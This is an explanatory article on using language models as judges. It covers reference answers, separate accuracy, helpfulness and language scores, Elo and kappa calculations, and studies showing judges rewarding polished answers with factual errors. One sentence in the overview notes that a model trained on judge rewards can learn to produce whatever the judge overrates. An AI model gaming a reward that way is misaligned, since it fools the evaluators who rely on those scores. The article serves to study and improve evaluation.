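# Reference answers and separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language in language model grading

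## How a language model grades an answer and why good prose can hide a mistake

Developers of language models need to know whether one model answers questions better than another. A script can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check the answers to most questions. A request to explain inflation or advise someone about a rash, for example, has many acceptable answers, and people competent to grade them are slow and expensive. Developers therefore use language models for much of this grading. A *judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, and the answer it grades is the *candidate answer*.

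A judge can give a fluent, detailed candidate answer a good grade despite a factual error. Evaluators commonly address this by putting a *reference answer* in the judge's prompt as the standard of correctness. They also commonly ask for separate scores on several *dimensions*, such as accuracy, helpfulness and language, instead of one *overall verdict*. Which remedy helps should depend on why the error didn't prevent a good grade.

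### What a judge receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set out the formats that most later work has kept. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives an instruction, a user's question and two candidate answers, A and B. The instruction lists qualities to consider (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail) and tells the judge not to favour an answer for its length or position. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. In *single grading*, the judge receives one candidate and the same list of qualities, and ends with a score from 1 to 10. *Reference-guided grading* adds a reference answer to the prompt and tells the judge to compare the candidates with it.

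Neither of the two basic prompts specifies how much accuracy should count relative to the other qualities. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric.

Each format has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison takes 15 comparisons per question for 6 models and 190 for 20 models. Its verdicts also depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, so they queried the judge twice and counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders. Single grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the grades may shift when the judge model changes. Researchers can also turn single grades into pairwise verdicts. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026)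 does this by grading each answer from 1 to 5 and counting the answer with the higher grade as the winner.

These grades have two main uses, benchmarking and training. On the benchmark MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 grades each of a model's 160 replies, and the average is the model's score. In training, the judge's grade becomes a reward, a number that the training process tries to increase. In the simplest arrangement, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses as a baseline, the reward for an answer is the number the judge returns. A grading mistake does more harm in training than in a ranking, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained phone-operating agents on rewards from several judges and from a rule-based checker. Training with the checker produced the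 best agents, and training with more accurate judges generally produced better agents.

### Agreement with people, and agreement by chance

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. On first-turn answers in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. For comparison, random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them.

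*Cohen's kappa* builds the baseline in. It subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, and divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose an expert and a judge each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

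| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Expert rejects | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 84 + 4 = 88 of the 100 answers, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Two graders who independently accepted 88% and 92% of answers would both accept 0.88 × 0.92 = 81.0% of them and both reject 0.12 × 0.08 = 1.0%. Chance agreement is therefore about 81.9%, and kappa is (0.880 − 0.819) / (1 − 0.819), or 0.34. A judge that accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also agree with the expert 88% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

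The table also shows that the judge accepted 8 of the 12 answers the expert rejected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that research has mostly tested whether judges rank answers as humans would, and has seldom examined what they miss. Missed mistakes may well be the larger part of the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, about 60–65% of the wrong verdicts from the three best judges were acceptances of incorrect answers.

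*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges. One of its test sets is *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which contains hard pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o matched 66.7% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.31, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.88. Tan and colleagues had found GPT-4o only slightly better than guessing, so the stronger judges of 2026 are much better at this kind of task.

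Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the difference to chance. But with their own chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, while the kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the gap.

### Missed errors and discounted errors

Someone in Canada asks why winters are cold. One candidate replies in two plain sentences: the Earth's axis is tilted, and in winter the northern half leans away from the Sun, so the light arrives at a lower angle and the days are shorter. The other candidate covers the same ground under neat headings, with a comparison to a torch held at a slant, and adds that the Earth is also at its farthest from the Sun in January. In fact it is at its nearest. A judge that spots the mistake might score the two answers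 like this:

| | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7.33 |
| Polished, with a mistake | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7.67 |

With equal weights, the worse answer wins by a third of a point. This is a *discounted error*, a mistake that the judge detects but that other qualities outweigh. Separate scores expose it, because the correct answer gets 9 for accuracy and the worse one gets 5. Anyone who cares about accuracy can then correct for it, for instance by changing the weights. The correct answer wins if accuracy counts for more than about 38% of the total and the other two dimensions split the rest evenly.

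Now suppose the judge makes the common mistake about January. It gives the polished answer 9 for accuracy, and the mean rises to 9.00. This is a *missed error*, a mistake the judge fails to detect. Both answers now score 9 for accuracy, and no choice of weights puts the correct one ahead. Even with all the weight on accuracy, they only tie. The scores no longer show which answer is correct, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a reference answer stating that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January.

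A judge that returns one verdict uses implicit weights rather than calculating a mean, and those weights may change from one question to the next. But both kinds of failure occur in practice.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 compare deliberately flawed answers, and they read its explanations. Even when it had detected errors, GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with several major factual errors to a short correct one. A judge that missed the errors often favoured the flawed answer over a shorter or less grammatical one.

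A language model can miss a mistake in an answer even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. Both candidates wrongly answered no. GPT-4 solved the puzzle correctly when asked it separately, but the wrong answers misled it during grading, and it called both accurate and preferred the clearer one.

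Newer models still sometimes misgrade severely. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 224 mathematics solutions by high-school students, using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off the expert's mark on 28.7% of the solutions, and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the solutions, was never that far off. Of Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements with the expert, 26 concerned the severity of an error, and in these the model often gave partial credit that the marking scheme did not allow. It looks more like the model gave these errors too little weight than missed them, though the category alone does not show which errors it detected. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on only 12.8% of solutions written by language models, so the rate for student work should not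 be applied to model-written solutions.

Some errors fall between the two failures. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, includes a hand-sorted list of 77 errors by one judge, POLLUX, and 96 by another, DeepSeek-R1. The main cause for both was a failure to identify the core of the answer, which is a miss. POLLUX had a relatively larger share of cases in which mostly plausible reasoning led to a verdict that contradicted it. In other cases, the judge detected that an answer was imperfect but not that it was fundamentally wrong. The accuracy score itself would then be too high, so the problem was not a low weight on accuracy.

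Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish judgment *error*, where the judge misestimates quality (accepting that the square root of 36 is 7, say), from judgment *bias*, where something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict. They took pairs of answers with a known better one and added 12 kinds of misleading cues, including citations, a confident tone and attractive formatting on the worse answer. The cues overturned 10.2% of the originally correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 42.4% of those by Prometheus-7B, a model tuned for judging. An overturned verdict doesn't show whether the confident tone kept the judge from detecting a weakness or outweighed one it had detected.

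Finding a mistake that a judge mentions but discounts requires reading the judge's explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) automates this reading. A second prompt supplies the judge's explanation and its verdict on one *criterion*, a specific requirement that an answer meets or fails, and asks whether the explanation supports the verdict. If the explanation says that the answer fails a requirement but the verdict is a pass, the judge may have discounted an error. The check cannot find a mistake that the explanation never mentions.

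### What each remedy should repair

The example suggests that scoring each dimension separately should help with errors the judge discounts, because a low accuracy score is not lost in a total. Reference answers should help with errors the judge misses, because they supply a fact it lacked or overlooked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends them for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

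This is a hypothesis for the experiments to test, and there are reasons to expect exceptions. A judge prompted to grade only accuracy may check facts it would otherwise have skimmed, and so catch some errors it would have missed. An error may also be harder to discount when the reference answer directly contradicts the candidate answer.

Separate scores stop being informative if good prose raises the judge's accuracy score, an effect called *halo*. A reference answer helps only if it is correct and the judge can tell whether the candidate answer agrees with it. Correctness is harder to ensure when another language model writes the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models of one family tend to share gaps in knowledge, so a GPT-based judge may give high scores to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise. A reference written by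 a model from the same family could contain the mistake it was meant to expose.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both remedies have precedents in machine translation that predate language model judges. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, which scores a translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with one or more human reference translations. The count is quick to compute and repeatable, but it penalises a correct translation that uses different words. The problem is worse for open-ended questions, where two good answers may have few phrases in common, and Zheng and colleagues dismissed such measures as ineffective for most of MT-Bench. A language model judge with a reference answer still compares the two texts, but it reads them instead of counting shared word sequences. It can in principle accept a paraphrase, but this adds uncertainty about whether it has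 read the texts correctly.

Separate scores have a similar history. Evaluators of translations have often rated *adequacy* (how much of the original's meaning survives) separately from *fluency* (how naturally the translation reads), because a fluent translation can be wrong. In 2014 Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt described a more detailed framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which gives evaluators a shared list of translation problems from which to build a measure suited to the job. Wu and Aji say they modelled their own three dimensions, accuracy, helpfulness and language, on the adequacy–fluency split and MQM.

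Someone who rates the adequacy of a translation can check it line by line against the source text, but a language model scoring the accuracy of an answer about winter has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training.

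## Three separate Elo ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

In 2023, Wu and Aji tested whether a judge in that position does better when its prompt asks about accuracy alone. Their judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, are long out of date, but Wu and Aji planted the errors themselves, so they knew which answers were wrong without relying on human graders. Human grades would have been unreliable, because the people in the study agreed with one another barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.08 between crowd workers and experts.

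### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji took their questions from a set of 80 published by the developers of the chatbot Vicuna. They kept 40, on general knowledge, common sense, counterfactuals and everyday matters such as how to deal with stress. They dropped mathematics, coding and estimation questions, which take expertise or extra effort to grade, and creative writing and role-play, where grades depend on taste. The results therefore don't cover technical questions, where a judge may find errors harder to detect.

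GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of the answer to each question. Six were about 100 words long:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor factual errors
- an answer with about three major factual errors
- a factually correct answer with two or three slips in spelling or grammar
- a factually correct answer with five or more serious grammatical mistakes

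The other six followed the same instructions but were about 50 words long. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones were false claims and bad advice. In response to a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of yoga and flute-playing. GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested errors, so Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

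The 12 versions form 66 pairs. Comparing each pair on 40 questions, in both orders of presentation, gives 66 × 40 × 2 = 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged them. Twenty "experts" judged a sample of 200. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English and not necessarily in the subjects of the questions.

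In the first round, the two models were prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail together and then choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

Wu and Aji converted these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. They treated each version as a player that starts at about 1,000 points. If versions A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

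E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes according to how far its actual score S_A differs from the expected one:

new R_A = R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A)

When two versions with equal ratings meet, each has an expected score of 0.5, and the winner takes 16 points from the loser. A version that leads by 400 points has an expected score of 0.91, so it gains only 3 points if it wins and loses 29 if it loses. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation over 10,000 random orders.

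GPT-4's overall verdicts gave the long answers with several minor errors a rating of 1206 and the short correct answers 1096. The expected score of the flawed answers is

1 / (1 + 10^(−110/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.531) = 0.65

The ratings imply that the flawed answer would win about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This is an estimate from each version's results against all the others, not a count of the 80 direct comparisons between these two. Claude-1's judgments also favored the flawed answer, which was rated 1182 against 1052.

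Some of this preference for length came from the prompt, which listed level of detail among the qualities to consider. GPT-4 rated the short correct answers 386 points below the long correct ones. It sometimes detected major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one, but these cases were exceptions. Short correct answers had a rating of 1096 and long answers with major errors had 861, which gives the short correct answer an expected score of 79% against the long one.

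Bad grammar lowered GPT-4's ratings more than major errors did. GPT-4 gave the long, correct answers with poor grammar an Elo rating of 771, which is 90 points below the fluent answers with major errors.

### Asking three questions instead of one

Wu and Aji's remedy was the *Multi-Elo Rating System*, which keeps a separate Elo rating for each of three dimensions. They defined the dimensions as follows:

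- *Accuracy* covers factual correctness and logical consistency.
- *Helpfulness* covers relevance, whether the answer addresses the question, and depth.
- *Language* covers clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone.

For the main results, GPT-4 received three independent queries about each pair, one per dimension. This is *one-at-a-time grading*, as against a single query for all the dimensions. GPT-4's ratings for the six long versions and the short correct one were:

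| Version | Overall | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| One minor error | 1415 | 1120 | 1378 | 1334 |
| Several minor errors | 1206 | 993 | 1248 | 1200 |
| Several major errors | 861 | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Correct, slips in spelling or grammar | 1213 | 1139 | 1196 | 1051 |
| Correct, poor grammar | 771 | 1018 | 908 | 560 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |

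On accuracy, the short correct answer now leads the long answer with several minor errors by 1158 to 993, which gives the short answer an expected score of 72%. The correct answer with poor grammar also overtakes the fluent answer with major errors, by 1018 to 794.

The improvement is confined to comparisons where another quality, such as length or grammar, had been competing with accuracy. The long correct answer and the long answer with one minor error are about equal in length and were meant to be equally well written, so there is little to outweigh the error in an overall rating. The correct answer's expected score is 60% under GPT-4's overall ratings and 61% under its accuracy ratings. Against the long answer with several minor errors, the correct answer's expected score falls from 83% to 77%. Asking about accuracy alone mostly stopped length and grammar from outweighing the errors GPT-4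 had found, and doesn't seem to have made it better at finding them.

Separate questions did little for the crowd workers because they seldom checked facts, and an accuracy rating can't reflect errors that the rater didn't notice. Even when asked only about accuracy, they rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, which means either kind had a nearly even chance of being judged more accurate. Wu and Aji had tried to ensure careful reading by recruiting only workers with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a 99% success rate, and by imposing a 20-second wait before each verdict. The experts did notice many of the errors, but they needed separate questions less because their overall ratings already followed their accuracy ratings closely.

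### Factual errors lower the language rating

Factual errors lowered GPT-4's language ratings and poor grammar lowered its accuracy ratings, so the three ratings don't measure separate qualities. Long answers with major factual errors scored 995 on language, against 1415 for long correct ones. That 420-point gap is slightly larger than the 406-point gap between the same two versions on accuracy. The effect of grammar on accuracy was smaller but still clear. The long answers with poor grammar contained no planted factual errors, yet they scored 1018 on accuracy, against 1200 for the correct answers in good English.

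The way Elo works could explain at least some of this. Elo ratings are relative to the pool, and the 12 ratings always average about 1,000, so a language rating of 995 does not mean that GPT-4 found the prose mediocre. Elo also reflects how often one version beats another, not by how much, so a large gap does not necessarily mean a large difference in quality. If GPT-4 judged one version's answers to be very slightly better written every time, the ratings would still move far apart.

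This matters most when two answers are equally good on the dimension being scored. The right verdict is then a tie, but the language models chose ties less often than people did. A judge that picks a winner between two equally well-written answers may base its choice on some other difference between them, which here was a factual error.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found a similar pattern when they asked judges which of two answers was correct. In each of 500 pairs, they added repetition after the conclusion of one answer. OpenAI's o3 chose the first answer 29% of the time when that answer contained the repetition and 81% when the second did. The repetition affected o3's choices mainly when both answers were correct or both were wrong. When exactly one was correct, the difference shrank to 7 percentage points, and its confidence interval included zero.

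However, tie-breaking can't explain all the ratings in Wu and Aji's table. On language, answers with major factual errors (995) came below those with spelling and grammar slips (1051), even though their language was better. On accuracy, correct answers with poor grammar (1018) came below answers with one minor factual error (1120).

Another explanation is that Wu and Aji define language to include clarity, coherence and tone as well as grammar. A judge could reasonably find that recommending flute yoga makes an answer about stress less coherent or gives it the wrong tone. The accuracy scores are harder to justify, since the definition of accuracy mentions only facts and logic. Still, broken grammar can obscure what an answer claims. One sample advises the reader "to connect with others so express your feelings", and a judge has to guess how the two parts are related before it can assess the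 advice.

The texts may also have differed in ways nobody intended. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch instead of changing a few facts in the correct answer, and it may have written less well when asked to make major errors.

Wu and Aji queried GPT-4 about each dimension separately, and also tried a single query that requested all three verdicts and told it to assess each dimension independently. With the single query, the gap in accuracy ratings between the correct answers and those with poor grammar grew from 182 points to 373. The gap between the correct answers and those with major errors grew much less, from 406 to 479. The answers were the same in both set-ups, so accidental differences between the texts can't explain why grammar counted for so much more in the single query. Wu and Aji suspected that the dimensions influence each other when a judge considers them together, which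 is called the halo effect.

With the compound query, the short correct answer still scored higher on accuracy than the long answer with several minor errors, by 1146 to 1054. But the long answer with one minor error scored higher than both, at 1221, whereas the independent queries put the short correct answer slightly ahead of it. Naming accuracy as a separate dimension partly corrected the ratings, and giving it its own query corrected them further. It is impossible to tell from these ratings how much of the remaining leakage is due to the halo effect.

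### Three ratings and one decision

Wu and Aji advise against merging the ratings because they find it unclear which quality should have priority. They would have developers decide which dimensions matter for their purpose. But a developer choosing a model must eventually pick one, and some training processes can learn only from a single number.

Averaging the three ratings brings back the original problem, because the long answer with several minor errors averages 1147 and the short correct answer only 1122. If helpfulness and language split the remaining weight evenly, accuracy must carry more than 42% of the weight for the correct answer to rank above that long answer, and more than 87% for it to rank above the long answer with only one minor error.

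Averaging the three ratings with equal weights can also give language more influence than accuracy, because the language ratings vary more. Across all 12 versions, GPT-4's accuracy ratings run from 746 to 1200, while its language ratings run from 465 to 1415, about twice the range. A developer could avoid this by ranking answers on accuracy first and using the other ratings only to separate close cases. Wu and Aji did not test this or any other rule for combining the ratings, so their study shows that separate ratings contain useful information about accuracy, but not how to turn it into a better overall verdict.

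### Errors that the judge had written itself

The experiment probably made errors easier for GPT-4 to catch than they would be in ordinary use. The prompts that produced the flawed answers told GPT-4 to list each error and explain why it was one, so in most cases the model had the information needed to recognise the error later. A model that makes a factual mistake unprompted often lacks the correct information. A judge that lacked the same information could not have got it from a reference answer, because the study provided none.

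Wu and Aji included Claude-1 as a judge because GPT-4 might favour its own writing. GPT-4 had drafted all 12 versions, so a general bias toward its own writing would not obviously have favoured the flawed ones. Claude-1 gave only overall verdicts, so the evidence that separate ratings help a language model judge comes from one version of GPT-4 on 40 questions.

### Whether the bias persists in 2026

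Norman and colleagues found some evidence that judges no longer favor long answers. Their audit, published in June 2026, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, and part of it measured *verbosity bias*, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. The highest score was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They describe the decline since 2023 as substantial and recommend that evaluators stop treating verbosity as a leading concern under standard pairwise prompts.

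The comparison with 2023 is weaker than it sounds. Norman and colleagues contrast their result with earlier reports that style and length explained 20–40% of the variance in verdicts, and they cite Wu and Aji for variance contributions of this kind. But Wu and Aji report no such figure. Their evidence on length consists of Elo ratings and a breakdown of each judge's choices by word count. The audit also measures the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which has to be squared before it can be compared with a share of variance. A correlation of 0.01 explains about 0.01% of the variance.

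Even if the near-zero correlations are accurate, they are hard to interpret. The test used the 2,391 human-graded comparisons in MT-Bench, where the longer answer may also be the better one. If so, a fair judge would show a positive correlation, and a judge showing none might be undervaluing detail. Wu and Aji avoided this problem by writing a long and a short version to the same specification. Norman and colleagues also used a single prompt template and switched off or restricted the judges' built-in reasoning. They caution against generalising beyond that set-up.

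More importantly, length is only one of the things that can outweigh a factual error, so a judge that is indifferent to length could still prefer a polished answer with a mistake in it. The audit didn't include planted errors, so its verbosity figures can't show whether a judge would notice a false claim in a well-organised answer or how heavily it would penalise the claim.

The audit's results on JudgeBench, the test set labelled for correctness, are more relevant. The strongest new judges do very well on JudgeBench, but GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, matched only 69.6% of the labels, hardly more than the much older GPT-4o. A judge that shares people's preferences is not necessarily good at recognising correct answers. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

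Remeli and Hardt provide the most encouraging evidence. They took five benchmarks with known answers, had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, compare answers in pairs without seeing the solutions, and ranked the competing models with a method closely related to Elo. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by true accuracy. On the fifth, SimpleQA, where the judge itself could answer only 4.9% of the questions, it ordered 20% differently. Correcting for answer length and formatting made little difference to the rankings.

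This test is much more favourable to the judge than Wu and Aji's request for an overall verdict. The prompt asked which answer was more likely to be correct, so it resembled their accuracy query and gave the judge no reason to reward detail. Style also tended to match accuracy, whereas Wu and Aji had deliberately set the two against each other. Answers that rambled after their conclusion were more often wrong, so a judge that penalised rambling would favour the more accurate models even if it checked nothing. A ranking also pools thousands of verdicts, so it can be right even when many of them are wrong. This helps little when each verdict is used as a training reward.

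The older worry remains for open-ended answers, which Remeli and Hardt did not test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes a written judgment. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more than 3,500 words containing contradictions and invented legal provisions, and the human examiners remarked that the text looked legitimate until read carefully. When another language model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

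## Whether separate scores stay separate: Arena-Hard-Auto and essay grading

Wu and Aji collected overall verdicts and separate ratings in different queries. Evaluators often ask for both in the same query, expecting the ratings to explain the verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the ratings do explain it. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

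For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with the answer of a fixed baseline model, such as GPT-4. Feuer and colleagues' prompt defines five dimensions:

- *Correctness* means accurate facts, no typos, and obedience to every instruction, including instructions about style and format.
- *Completeness* means that the answer contains everything its reader needs.
- *Safety* means responding only to the safe parts of a harmful request.
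- *Conciseness* means no rambling or unnecessary detail.
- *Style* means varied vocabulary and sentence structure, a conversational tone, and no formulaic lists or summaries.

On each dimension, the judge picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and briefly justifies its choice. It then considers how much each dimension should count for the question and gives an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt tells the judge not to mix the dimensions and not to write its own answer first, so the judge scores correctness without any reference answer. The original benchmark required the judge to write its own answer first.

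### How much of the verdict follows from the scores

Feuer and colleagues converted the labels to numbers from 1 to 5 and ran a regression. For comparison *i*, let f_i1 to f_i5 be the five dimension scores and o_i the overall verdict. The regression finds the weights β that best reproduce the verdicts:

o_i = β₀ + β₁f_i1 + β₂f_i2 + β₃f_i3 + β₄f_i4 + β₅f_i5 + ε_i

The last term, ε_i, is whatever the weighted scores fail to reproduce. If ô_i is the verdict that the equation predicts and ō is the average verdict, the share of variation explained is

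R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

A second version of the equation adds the square of each score and the product of each pair. It can capture rules such as "style counts only if the answer is correct", but it explained only two to four percentage points more.

This is a lenient test, because the weights can take any value. A judge that looked at nothing except style would get an R² of 1. A low R² means that no single set of weights reproduces the verdicts. The unexplained shares, after the second equation, were:

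| Judge | Unexplained variation in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges fail to apply their instructions. But some of the unexplained variation may come from the instructions themselves, which tell the judge to choose new weights for each question. Suppose a judge copies its correctness score into the verdict for factual questions and its style score for creative ones, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. If the two scores vary independently and by the same amount, the regression gives each a weight of one half and leaves 50% of the variation unexplained, even though every verdict follows exactly from the scores. If the scores instead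 have a correlation of 0.8, the same switching leaves 10% unexplained. Feuer and colleagues define a way to fit separate weights to clusters of similar questions, but the shares in the table come from one set of weights for the whole benchmark.

Changing weights can't easily explain why the share runs from 26% to about 90% among judges that received the same prompt. Formatting failures may account for a little of the difference. Without reasoning, DeepSeek returned unreadable dimension scores in 13–17% of cases, against less than 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Feuer and colleagues counted these as ties, which may not match the verdict. But most of DeepSeek's scores were readable, and they still predicted almost nothing about which answer it preferred, so a developer would learn very little from its correctness scores about why an answer had won.

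The mismatch disappears in the final leaderboard. Arena-Hard-Auto turns the verdicts into one Elo-style rating per model, and when Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on these ratings, the simple equation explained 99.8% of the variation and the longer one 100%. They argue that the conversion hides how uncertain the verdicts are. Averaging must also contribute, since oddities in single verdicts tend to cancel out over 500 questions. The small number of models may contribute too. The longer equation has 21 coefficients and none of the study's groups contains more than 12 models, so if each model has one rating, the equation will fit perfectly whatever the ratings are.

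### Why the dimensions rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of dimensions. They call this *factor collapse* and take it to mean that judges can't distinguish the dimensions, so that the five scores give little more information than one.

The correlations could also arise without any fault in the judge. They appear to be across models, and one group of models ranges from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers are likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written, while GPT-4's are better in all three respects, so even a perfect judge would give correlated scores for correctness, completeness and style. Height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren for a similar reason, because both increase with age.

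A high correlation across models is even compatible with a judge that always separates the dimensions. Suppose a judge scores three models on two questions:

| Model | Question 1: correctness, style | Question 2: correctness, style | Average: correctness, style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Middling | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Strong | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 |

No answer gets the same score for correctness and style, but each model's average score is the same for both, so the averages have a correlation of 1 across models.

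People's ratings can be just as closely related. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that correctness correlates with overall helpfulness at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot replies with human ratings. A judge that reproduced those ratings exactly would have the same correlation. The raters may have been subject to halo themselves, but the correlation isn't enough to establish that either.

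Changing one quality on purpose and seeing which scores change gives better evidence that a judge confuses one quality with another. For example, when Wu and Aji planted factual errors in answers, GPT-4's language ratings fell. Such a test would be harder to interpret with the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, because its definition of correctness includes typos and instructions about style. A judge that lowered the correctness score of a badly typed answer would be following the prompt.

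### Changing one fact, or the tone

Before the regression study, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to estimate how much weight judges implicitly give each dimension. They had judges score the same five dimensions and give an overall verdict, then correlated each dimension with the overall score across models. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlations were 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

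Feuer and colleagues took this as evidence that judges favour style and completeness. However, the correlation doesn't show how much weight judges gave to style. If a judge chose its preferred answer first and then gave a style score to match, the correlation would also be 0.999. This is plausible because a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B ranked above GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. Such answers seem unlikely to earn high marks for style under a definition like the 2025 prompt's, which includes creativity and a conversational tone.

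Their other experiment avoids the problem by changing the answers. They took the answers of the best-scoring model, altered all of them in one respect, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again with the same instructions. The researchers introduced the factual errors themselves, changing one important claim per answer, for example from "always" to "never". For the other versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers under orders to leave the factual claims alone. The model's benchmark score fell by the following amounts:

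| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes caused these differences in score, and a wrong fact lowered the model's score far less than an irritating tone did. But sarcasm affects a whole answer, whereas the factual error may occupy a single sentence, so the table doesn't measure the relative weight of accuracy and tone in general.

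The 13% also mixes missed and discounted errors. The correctness scores could separate the two, but the overall losses can't.

### Consistency depends on the answers in the sample

Statistics borrowed from educational testing can make separate scores look reliable. In the 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues calculated *Cronbach's alpha* for each dimension. Alpha is high when the questions in a test rank the candidates, in this case models, in much the same way. They found an alpha of around 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, which they describe as excellent.

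Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that such a number can't measure the judge, since it also depends on the answers being judged. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions out of known statements and gave each question a checklist of ten claims, so Zhu knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against its checklist. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong.

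For yes-or-no items, alpha takes a form called KR-20:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of items on the checklist, p_j is the share of answers that satisfy item *j*, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The 180 answers contained an average of 5.51 of their ten claims, with a standard deviation of 2.16. Each item was satisfied about 55% of the time, so the sum is roughly 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.47, and the coefficient is

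10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52

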